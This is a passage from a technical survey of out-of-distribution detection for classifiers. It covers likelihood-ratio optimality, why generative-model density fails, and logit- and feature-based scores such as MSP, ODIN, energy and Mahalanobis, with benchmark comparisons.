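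No score does better than this ratio, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about deciding between two hypotheses. Let $A$ be the set of inputs whose ratio is at least $t$, and let $B$ be any other set a detector might accept with the same ID probability. The part of $A$ outside $B$ and the part of $B$ outside $A$ then have equal ID probability $m$. The OOD density is at most $p(x \mid \text{ID})/t$ everywhere in $A$, so the part of $A$ outside $B$ has an OOD probability of at most $m/t$. The OOD density is greater than $p(x \mid \text{ID})/t$ everywhere outside $A$, so the part of $B$ outside $A$ has an OOD probability of at least $m/t$. Accepting $A$ therefore never lets in more OOD inputs than accepting $B$. This holds for every $t$, so no other score has a higher ROC curve at any point or a larger AUROC.

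Paplhám and colleagues point out that the same ratio is best whether someone limits one of the errors or assigns a penalty to each, although the threshold differs.

The lemma can also be applied to the mistake-based definition of OOD, using different distributions in the ratio. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) applies it to classifiers that may decline to answer, comparing an input's likelihood among inputs the classifier gets right with its likelihood among those it gets wrong. A picture that could equally well be a cat or a dog may have a high ratio of ID to OOD density but a low ratio of right to wrong predictions. Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty on data where several people had labeled each input. Some methods ranked near the top for one task and near the bottom for another.

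In practice nobody knows $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$, and even $p(x \mid \text{ID})$ is hard to estimate for images. Training a second classifier, called a binary discriminator, to tell ID samples from OOD samples avoids estimating either density. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the discriminator's ideal output is the posterior. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) estimates the ratio this way for individual pixels, using substitute outliers in place of the unknown OOD data. A detector trained this way is optimal only for OOD inputs distributed like the ones in training. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend a training OOD distribution that covers every possible input, because the posterior is undefined wherever both densities are zero.

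### A threshold from costs

The posterior also leads directly to a threshold. Let $c_o$ be the cost of accepting an OOD input and $c_i$ the cost of rejecting an ID input, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If $q = p(\text{ID} \mid x)$, accepting the input has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,c_o$ and rejecting it has an expected cost of $q\,c_i$. Accepting is the better choice when $(1-q)\,c_o \le q\,c_i$, or

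$$p(\text{ID} \mid x) \ge \frac{c_o}{c_o + c_i}$$

If accepting an OOD input is nine times as costly as rejecting an ID input, the system should accept only inputs that are at least 90% likely to be ID. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the same rule is

$$r(x) \ge \frac{c_o}{c_i} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Here the share of OOD inputs matters, although it has no effect on the ranking.

A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows how much. Let ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$, and let OOD inputs follow $N(2,1)$. The likelihood ratio simplifies to

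$$r(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-2)^2/2}} = e^{2-2x}$$

It falls steadily as $x$ grows, so the best detector accepts every $x$ below some cutoff. With $c_o/c_i = 9$ and equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the cutoff is about −0.1. The detector then accepts fewer than 2% of OOD inputs but rejects 54% of ID inputs. If only 1% of all inputs are OOD, the cutoff moves to about 2.2, beyond the center of the OOD distribution. The detector then rejects only 1.4% of ID inputs but accepts 58% of OOD inputs. The cutoff moves even though $c_o/c_i$ is unchanged, because rejecting a given fraction of ID inputs does more total harm when nearly all inputs are ID.

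The rule assumes that rejecting an OOD input has no cost. If a person has to review every rejected input, ID or OOD, at a cost of $c_r$, the rejection cost no longer depends on $q$. The system should then accept an input when $q \ge 1 - c_r/c_o$, which has the same form as Chow's rule.

Few deployed systems can use these formulas directly, because their scores are not correct posteriors and their developers don't know how many OOD inputs will arrive. Developers usually estimate $\gamma$ from held-out data instead.

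### Why density alone is a different score

When the OOD distribution is unknown, a detector can use $p(x \mid \text{ID})$ alone and reject inputs that are improbable under the training distribution, but this omits the other term in the ratio, $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$.

In the example with two normal distributions, the ID density is highest at 0 and falls equally on both sides. Only 0.3% of ID inputs lie as far from 0 as $x = -3$, so a detector based on density would almost always reject an input there. But $-3$ is far less likely under the OOD distribution, since it lies five standard deviations from the OOD mean. The likelihood ratio is $e^8$, or about 3,000 to 1 in favor of ID. At $x = 1$ the ratio is exactly 1, which gives no evidence either way, even though the ID density there is more than 50 times as high as at $-3$.

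This lowers the detector's performance overall. The ratio ranks a random ID input above a random OOD input when the ID value is smaller, which happens with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of $N(0,1)$. The density ranks the ID input higher when its value is closer to 0, which happens with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{2})^2 + (1-\Phi(\sqrt{2}))^2 \approx 0.86$. When each detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, the ratio detector also accepts 36% of OOD inputs, and the density detector accepts 48%.

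Li and colleagues use the example to show that a better model of the ID data can be a worse detector. Suppose a developer fits a normal distribution $N(\mu, 1)$ to the ID data and uses its density as the score. The most accurate fit is $\mu = 0$, but the AUROC keeps rising as $\mu$ moves toward minus infinity, because the density then decreases over the whole range where the data lie and ranks inputs almost exactly as the ratio does. However, the developer could not know to move $\mu$ left rather than right without knowing where the OOD inputs are.

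Density would be the right score if OOD inputs were spread evenly over all possible inputs. If every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, this uniform distribution has a density of 1 everywhere, and the likelihood ratio reduces to $p(x \mid \text{ID})$. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that ranking pictures by density is equivalent to telling the training data from uniform noise, which looks like television static. Airplanes and cats both look different from static, and Bitterwolf and colleagues doubt that separating some natural pictures from static helps much in detecting other natural pictures.

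Bishop showed in 1994 that density gives the best accept-or-reject decision if novel inputs are uniformly distributed. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) extend this result to the AUROC. They argue that developers can measure density in coordinates other than raw pixels, and that OOD inputs may be close to uniform in some of them.

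The choice of coordinates changes the ranking by density. If an ID variable $x$ follows $N(0,1)$ and we record $u = e^x$ instead, the density of $u$ is the density of $x$ divided by $e^x$, the rate at which the new scale stretches the old one. The density of $x$ is 0.40 at $x = 0$ and 0.24 at $x = -1$, but the density of $u$ at the same two points is 0.40 and 0.66, so their order is reversed. The likelihood ratio gives the same ranking on both scales because the stretching factor divides both densities and cancels.

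Järve and colleagues suspect that a transformation which makes OOD inputs uniformly distributed always exists. In one dimension, one such transformation replaces $x$ with the share of OOD inputs that lie below it. It stretches the scale around $x$ by a factor of $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$, so the ID density on the new scale is the likelihood ratio. But computing this transformation requires the OOD distribution, which is unknown.

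Rare inputs can also get a low density even when they are familiar. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the data and each cat breed 5%. A model that has learned these frequencies will typically give a dog a density 100 times lower than a cat, although both are equally familiar to a classifier that only has to tell dogs from cats.

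### What generative models do in practice

Researchers have tried density as a score many times, because a generative model, which learns to produce pictures like its training data, can often compute the density of a given picture. PixelCNN++, for example, assigns each pixel a probability based on the pixels before it, and the product of these probabilities is the density of the whole picture.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and tested it on pictures from other datasets. They scored each picture by its negative log-density per pixel, with OOD as the positive class. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the AUROC was 15.8%, far below the 50% of random guessing. The model gave a random house number a higher density than a random CIFAR-10 picture about 84% of the time. A threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers would also have rejected 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

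Reversing the sign of the score would fix this result but worsen others. The AUROC was 74.8% for photographs of places, which reversal would reduce to 25.2%. For CIFAR-100, whose images most resemble CIFAR-10's, the AUROC was 52.4%, close to chance. The model separated Gaussian noise perfectly, which fits Bitterwolf and colleagues' analysis, but its AUROC was 44.2% on noise in which each value is one of two extremes. CIFAR-10 contains nothing like that pattern, so this failure probably comes from errors in the model's estimates rather than from the true density.

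Later models did not remove the problem. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, used a continuous normalizing flow, a model that turns random noise into a picture by a smooth, reversible path. If $z$ is the noise from which the flow would produce the picture $x$, the log-density of the picture is

$$\log p(x) = \log p_0(z) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x} \right|$$

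where $p_0$ is the density of the noise and the last term measures how much the path compresses or stretches space around the picture. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, this score had an AUROC of 0.105. In the opposite direction, trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, it reached 0.980. The flow seems to give higher densities to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures whichever of the two it has learned from.

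One explanation is that simple pictures get high densities. House numbers often have plain backgrounds, which make each pixel easy to predict. The average log-density that a model $P_\theta$ gives to inputs from any distribution $Q$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -H(Q) - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta)$$

Here $H(Q)$ is the entropy of $Q$, which is higher for less predictable inputs, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta)$ measures how badly the model fits them. Suppose the ID data have an entropy of 3 and a KL term of 0, while the OOD data have an entropy of 1 and a KL term of 1.5. The average log-likelihood is then −3 for the ID data and −2.5 for the OOD data, so the OOD data score higher on average even though the model fits the ID data perfectly.

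*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) starts from a decomposition of this kind and shows that raising the entropy of OOD inputs improves detection. Experiments on ten pairs of datasets confirmed this. Detection still improved when the flow received Gaussian noise instead of the picture, and the picture's content affected only the strength of the noise. This suggests that the order of the densities depends mainly on entropy rather than on what a picture shows.

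Another explanation is that samples from a high-dimensional distribution can lie far from the point of highest density. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If those numbers were independent draws from $N(0,1)$, the density would be highest at the origin, but nearly every sample would lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from it. A typicality test therefore rejects inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. Li and colleagues object that whether an input counts as typical depends on what is measured. The origin is atypical in its distance from the center but typical in the average of its coordinates, which is 0. Other researchers, whom Bomatter and colleagues cite, blame errors in the fitted model instead.

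Bomatter and colleagues compared several corrections:

- DoSE combines the log-density with its two parts in the formula above and checks how common each value is in the training data.
- The complexity correction adds the size of the picture as a compressed PNG file to its log-density. This amounts to a likelihood ratio in which the compressor stands in for the OOD model.
- WAIC trains five models and subtracts the variance of their log-densities from the mean.
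- Their own method, SITN, runs the flow backward and tests whether the resulting noise looks like independent draws from $N(0,1)$.

The table gives some of the AUROCs, with the training dataset first and the OOD dataset second. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits.

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | CelebA, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-density | 0.105 | 0.496 | 0.980 | 0.179 |
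| Typicality | 0.790 | 0.421 | 0.954 | 0.656 |
| DoSE | 0.802 | 0.432 | 0.984 | 0.776 |
| Complexity correction | 0.782 | 0.615 | 0.729 | 0.077 |
| WAIC | 0.332 | 0.450 | 0.745 | 0.449 |
| SITN | 0.946 | 0.671 | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Typicality and DoSE fix the best-known failure, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but do worse than chance on portraits. The complexity correction fails badly when the training data are portraits. SITN is the most consistent, but it scores only 0.671 on portraits and would still accept many of them. It also flags some CIFAR-10 pictures with large plain backgrounds, because the flow does not turn them into proper noise.

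SITN's sensitivity may be unwelcome in some applications. It reached an average AUROC of 0.85 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, such as blurred or snowy ones, when the corrupted images were counted as OOD. Under the label-based definition, a blurred image of a dog is still ID, but a detector that separates it this well from a sharp one will tend to reject it.

Small details of image preparation can also produce good results for the wrong reason. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier diffusion-based detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the smaller images, which blurred them, but 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones instead.

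Some of the more promising results come from modeling the density of a classifier's features instead of pixels. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise step by step, on the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its log-density separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.524 for PixelCNN++ on pixels. With the two datasets swapped, the diffusion model's AUROC was 0.731. The classifier has learned to tell the ten classes apart, so its features leave out much of the background detail that dominates a density over pixels.

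A more accurate density does not always help in feature space either. Li and colleagues fitted one normal distribution per class to the features of an ImageNet-1K classifier, then deliberately worsened the fit by gradually replacing the measured spread of the features with an equal spread in every direction. Detection of new classes from ImageNet-OOD improved at each step. They also tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet-1K, using its error at removing noise as the score. It did reasonably well on iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals but failed on Textures, whose patterns it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

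## Scores computed from the classifier's outputs

Developers have to train a density model as a second model, but the classifier already computes $K$ logits for every input, and most scores based on these logits require almost no extra computation. Detectors that use these scores are post-hoc, meaning developers add them to a finished classifier without retraining it.

### The largest probability

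The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the predicted class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k = \frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

A classifier tends to give its predicted class a lower probability when the input is unfamiliar. Even if this maximum softmax probability (MSP) is much too high, a detector based on it may still work, because only the order of the scores matters. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 tests, the MSP separated random noise from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 90%, even though the noise had an average MSP of 91%, because most of the digits scored higher.

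They tested the score on images, text and speech. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 85% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 75% |
| Movie reviews | Product reviews | 95% |
| Newspaper text | Blog posts | 61% |
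| English speech | Chinese speech | 85% |

Some of these tests involve no new classes. The movie-review classifier labels reviews as positive or negative, and those labels also fit product reviews. The network for newspaper text labels parts of speech, which blog posts have too. Under the label-based definition, a detector should accept the product reviews and the blog posts.

Another of their speech experiments shows a weakness of the MSP. The MSP is low only when the classifier spreads its probability over several classes, and an unfamiliar input need not cause that. Background noise raised a network's error rate only from 29.69% to 30.43%, so its probabilities changed little. Across several kinds of noise and Chinese speech, the MSP's average AUROC was 80%. An additional module trained to tell clean recordings from artificially distorted ones reached 97%.

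*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an example. Suppose an input has a 0.1 probability of being ID and a 0.09 probability of being both ID and a cat. Softmax probabilities are conditional on the input being ID, so the probability for "cat" is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. The softmax output doesn't include the 0.1 probability of being ID, which would have justified rejecting the input.

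### Entropy

The MSP uses only the largest probability. Entropy measures how evenly all $K$ probabilities are spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy $H(p)$ of the predicted probabilities is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely. Since a higher score should mean "more in-distribution", the score is $-H(p)$. With two classes it ranks inputs exactly as the maximum softmax probability (MSP) does, but with three or more the rankings can differ. For example, the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. The entropy score therefore ranks the first input, which resembles two classes, as more in-distribution than the second, which resembles all three.

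In practice the difference is often small. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the probabilities from an even split, which equals $\log K - H(p)$ and so ranks inputs the same way as negative entropy. Its results were close to those of the MSP.

### ODIN: temperature and a nudge to the input

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the MSP but changed both the softmax and the picture. Their detector, ODIN, divides every logit by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

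$$S(x; T) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

Setting $T = 1$ gives the MSP. ODIN often uses $T = 1000$, which makes all the probabilities nearly equal. Salehi and colleagues note that this temperature is far higher than those used in calibration, which adjusts probabilities to match how often the classifier is right.

Suppose a network sorts pictures into dogs, cats and trucks. A photograph of a dog has logits (9, 6, 0), because dogs look more like cats than like trucks, and an unfamiliar picture has logits (4, 0, 0). The MSP is 0.952 for the dog and 0.965 for the unfamiliar picture, which ranks them in the wrong order. At $T = 1000$ the scores are 0.33467 and 0.33422, so the dog ranks higher.

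At $T = 1$, the closest rival has the most influence on the score, and for the dog that rival is "cat". At a high temperature, the ranking depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the others:

$$\frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j} (z_{\max} - z_j)$$

This is 6 for the dog and 4 for the unfamiliar picture. Liang, Li and Srikant observed a similar pattern in a CIFAR-10 network. For a photograph of a dog, the "dog" output was close to the "cat" output but far from the vehicle outputs, while for an unfamiliar picture the outputs below the highest were close together.

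ODIN also changes each pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\right)$$

ODIN then scores $\tilde{x}$ instead of $x$. Replacing $x$ with $\tilde{x}$ raises $\log S$ by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Liang, Li and Srikant found that this sum tends to be larger for ID pictures, so their scores rise more. This step requires computing a gradient and running the network a second time.

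For a DenseNet, a type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced FPR95 on crops from Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) from 34.7% with the MSP to 4.3%. ODIN helped much less when the new classes came from the same dataset as the known ones. In a test with 80 classes of CIFAR-100 as ID and the other 20 as OOD, it reduced FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

### Tuning on the test distribution

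Liang, Li and Srikant tuned ODIN's settings on the same kinds of pictures it was supposed to detect. For each OOD dataset, they set aside 1,000 pictures, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. They then tested on the remaining pictures from that dataset. They reported that the choice of OOD pictures for tuning seemed unimportant, but a deployed detector has no labeled sample of the OOD inputs it will receive.

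Hsu and colleagues removed this advantage. They fixed $T$ at 1000 and chose the $\varepsilon$ that most increased the scores of held-out ID pictures, so they could use the same $\varepsilon$ for every OOD dataset. The table gives the share of OOD pictures that each detector rejected while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| OOD dataset | MSP | ODIN tuned on that dataset | ODIN tuned without OOD data |
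|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 47.4% | 92.4% | 51.9% |
| LSUN, resized | 56.3% | 96.2% | 59.2% |
| SVHN | 40.5% | 86.2% | 48.7% |

Most of ODIN's advantage over the MSP disappeared, probably because the best $\varepsilon$ depends on how strongly the change affects OOD pictures, which cannot be determined from ID pictures alone.

However, tuning may not explain the whole drop, because Hsu and colleagues copied the tuned figures from another paper. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the version without OOD tuning did better than the tuned one on two of the three datasets, which suggests that something else differed between the experiments. The version without OOD tuning also rejected far more OOD pictures than the MSP on all three datasets, for instance 59.4% against 22.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

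Hsu and colleagues then tested new classes and new styles separately. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 kinds of object and tested it on photographs of 172 other kinds. The MSP reached an AUROC of 75.1% and ODIN 69.9%. On quick line drawings of the *known* objects, the MSP reached 78.8% and ODIN 96.4%. They counted the drawings as OOD, but under the label-based definition a detector should accept them, so ODIN's high AUROC on the drawings is a fault.

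### What softmax discards

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) says that ODIN's high temperature turns the softmax score back into something like a logit, and traces later scores based on raw logits to this finding. But a high temperature recovers only the differences between the logits, not their overall level.

Two scores keep this level as well. The maximum logit is simply $z_{\max}$. The energy score is the logarithm of the denominator in the softmax formula:

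$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

The name comes from physics. The energy is the negative of this quantity, so familiar inputs should have low energy and a high score. Three sets of logits show how the scores differ:

| Logits | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | 0.13 | 5 | 5.02 |
| (2, −2, −3) | 0.976 | 0.13 | 2 | 2.02 |
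| (5, 5, 5) | 0.333 | 1.10 | 5 | 6.10 |

The first two inputs have the same gaps between their logits, so they have the same MSP and entropy. Their maximum logits differ by 3, and so do their energy scores.

This difference is useful if familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits. Training gives some reason to expect this, because each step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a CIFAR-10 picture had an MSP of 1.0 and a house number from SVHN had 0.99, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

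The level can also be misleading, because the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same amount to all of a picture's logits changes neither the loss nor the predicted class, but if the amount differs between pictures, it can put their energy scores in any order. If extra brightness happened to raise every logit equally, the energy score would make bright pictures look more familiar, while the MSP would not change.

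This also weakens the theoretical case for energy. Liu and colleagues point out that ranking inputs by energy is the same as ranking them by a density proportional to $e^{S_{\text{energy}}(x)}$. But the classifier's loss does not make this the density of the training data, and even if it did, density is not always the best score.

### Maximum logit and energy in tests

The maximum logit is meant for classifiers with many similar classes, such as the dog breeds in ImageNet-1K. A clear photograph of a dog may fit several breeds. If three breeds each get a logit of 5, as in the table's last row, the MSP is low even though the picture clearly shows a dog. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues argued in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) that a detector should not reject a picture merely because its exact class is hard to determine.

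The maximum logit made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, with an average AUROC of 90.22% against 90.08% for the MSP. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that gain came from artificial images of blobs, where the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of 69 new kinds of scene, the AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%, and FPR95 worsened slightly, from 88% to 89%.

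The maximum logit also works when a picture can have several correct labels, such as "person" and "bicycle". Softmax makes the class probabilities sum to one, so two correct labels can't both have a probability near one. Hendrycks and colleagues found that applying softmax to such a classifier lowered the AUROC by 19.6% on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

The energy score is usually close to the maximum logit. Taking the logarithm of the MSP formula gives

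$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = z_{\max} - \log S_{\text{MSP}}(x)$$

The last term adds between 0 and $\log K$. It is close to 0 when one class dominates and largest when all classes tie. If two inputs have the same maximum logit, the one about which the classifier is less certain therefore gets the higher energy score. This helps when a photo shows a dog that fits several breeds, but it also raises the score of an unfamiliar picture that weakly resembles many classes.

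Liu and colleagues tested the energy score on CIFAR-10 against six OOD datasets. Average FPR95 was 51.0% for the MSP, 35.7% for ODIN and 33.0% for energy. The AUROCs were much closer, at 90.9%, 91.1% and 91.9%. On SVHN and Textures, energy had a lower FPR95 than the MSP but also a lower AUROC, so the better score depended on the threshold. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier on outliers to widen the energy gap between in-distribution and OOD inputs, but this extra training means the detector is no longer post-hoc.

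A high temperature makes the energy score worse. For large $T$,

$$T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T} \approx T \log K + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k$$

so the ranking approaches that of the average logit, and the largest logit loses its special role. In the test on COCO, the average logit had an AUROC of 55.5%, compared with 90.3% for the maximum.

### Confidence far from the training data

Scores based on logits can also fail because of the network itself. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

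Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what follows from this. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outward along a straight line. There are finitely many regions, and the line cannot leave one and come back, because the regions are convex. Beyond some distance it therefore stays in a single region, where

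$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

for some fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$. If $m$ is the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$, its lead over another class $j$ is

$$\alpha \, (v_m - v_j) \cdot x + (a_m - a_j)$$

This lead grows without limit, so the probability of class $m$ approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have the same $v_k$ in a region. Hein and colleagues consider such a match hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. A fixed temperature doesn't help, because it only divides the growing lead by a constant. ODIN's change to the input raises the confidence further.

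The maximum logit and the energy score avoid the problem only in some directions. If $v_m \cdot x$ is positive, both scores grow without limit as the input moves farther away, so an input that is far enough away scores higher than any training picture. If it is negative, both scores fall and the detector eventually rejects the input.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and no image can lie arbitrarily far away. Hein and colleagues therefore tested how much they had to scale up images of random noise before a network became 99.9% confident. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them. So a network can be highly confident on meaningless images within that range, although the proof doesn't guarantee it.

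### How the scores rank now

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests these scores with a CIFAR-10 classifier on six OOD datasets. It also tests them with CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with class names, on three sets of classes outside ImageNet-1K. *DCAC* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests them with an ordinary ImageNet-1K classifier on four datasets that differ plainly from its classes. Each cell gives the average FPR95 (lower is better), then the average AUROC. GEN is a newer entropy-type score.

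| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, CLIP | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.2% / 89.8% | 78.8% / 77.2% | 64.8% / 82.8% |
| GEN | 41.0% / 90.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Maximum logit | 48.2% / 89.9% | 77.5% / 77.0% | not tested |
| Energy | 48.3% / 90.0% | 81.6% / 74.8% | 57.5% / 87.0% |
| ODIN | 63.8% / 86.3% | not tested | not tested |

No score is best by FPR95 in every comparison. The MSP is best on CIFAR-10, the maximum logit is narrowly best with CLIP, and energy beats the MSP on the ordinary ImageNet-1K classifier. Both teams were promoting their own detectors, but neither had an obvious reason to favor one of these older scores over another.

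On CIFAR-10, the MSP and energy scores have almost the same AUROC but differ by 11 points in FPR95. The threshold for FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images, so a score that ranks most images well can still do badly on FPR95 if it gives a few ID images very low values.

The order on CIFAR-10 is also the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found in 2020. The two papers used partly different OOD datasets, which explains some of the reversal, but it also appears on datasets they share. On SVHN, energy had an FPR95 of about 35% in both papers, while the MSP's was 48.5% in 2020 and 25.8% in 2025. The pattern is the same on Textures. The networks differed, and their training probably did too, which seems to have affected the MSP far more than energy. A ranking from one classifier may therefore not hold for another, even with the same classes and OOD pictures.

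Liang, Hou and colleagues' own score, LogitGap, had the best FPR95 of the post-hoc scores in the CIFAR-10 test, at 34.9%. LogitGap is the average gap between the largest logit and the others, which also determines ODIN's ranking at high temperatures. They usually compute it from only the highest logits, because they found that the lowest ones overlap heavily between ID and OOD pictures and mostly add noise.

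## Scores computed from internal features and from text descriptions

A classifier's logits contain less information than the features they are computed from. ResNet-50, a common image network, computes 2,048 features and, for ImageNet-1K, 1,000 logits, each a weighted sum of those features. There are therefore at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features can change without changing any logit. If an unfamiliar picture differs from the training pictures only in those directions, no score based on logits can detect it. Several detectors therefore use the features $h(x)$ themselves.

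### Distance to the nearest class

The Mahalanobis score measures how far a picture's features lie from those of the closest known class. Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Developers run the training set through the finished network once. They compute the mean feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share:

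$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} h(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k} \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} (h(x_i) - \mu_k)(h(x_i) - \mu_k)^\top$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of training pictures in class $k$ and $N$ is the total. The matrix describes how much the features vary around their class means and which of them vary together. For a new input, the detector computes the distance to every class mean and uses the negative of the smallest one as the score:

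$$d_k(x) = (h(x) - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_k), \qquad S(x) = -\min_k d_k(x)$$

The inverse matrix gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. Suppose two features vary independently around their class means, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A picture that differs from the mean by 2 in the first feature has a distance of $2^2/2^2 = 1$. If it differs by 2 in the second feature instead, the distance is $2^2/0.5^2 = 16$.

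For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, the detector stores about six million numbers. Its only tunable setting is the threshold. According to *Igeood* (2022), the 2018 version also altered the input before scoring it and computed distances in several layers of the network. It then combined these distances with weights that had to be fitted on both ID and OOD examples. Most later work uses only the last layer of features.

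The score assumes that the features of each class are normally distributed, with a covariance shared by all classes. Under this assumption, the log-density of $x$ in class $k$ is $-d_k(x)/2$ plus a constant, so the score ranks inputs by their density under the best-fitting class. Like any density, it does not depend on the OOD distribution.

The relative Mahalanobis score, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds a substitute for that distribution. Developers fit one more normal distribution to all training features together, regardless of class. If $d_0(x)$ is the distance to its mean, computed with its own covariance matrix, the score is

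$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = d_0(x) - \min_k d_k(x)$$

Up to constants, this is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio between the closest class and the training data as a whole. A feature that responds to something unrelated to the classes, such as overall brightness, contributes about equally to both distances and cancels out. Ren and colleagues intended the score for near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the known classes. The substitute still comes from ID data, however, so it may be a poor model of the inputs a deployed detector receives.

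### Why the length of the feature vector matters

The Mahalanobis score works well on some networks and badly on others that classify just as accurately. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two vision transformers on NINCO, a hand-checked OOD test set from Bitterwolf and colleagues. The SwinV2-B was more accurate on ImageNet-1K than the ViT-B (87.1% versus 84.5%) but had a worse FPR95 (58.2% versus 31.3%).

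Müller and Hein traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If the features of a class followed a normal distribution in about a thousand dimensions, nearly all of its feature vectors would have about the same length. In the SwinV2-B, the lengths varied widely within and between classes. Pictures with short feature vectors got high scores whether they were ID or OOD. A picture of a single color tends to have a short feature vector because it contains little for the network to respond to, so such pictures were often mistaken for ID.

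Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before computing anything else:

$$\hat{h}(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert}$$

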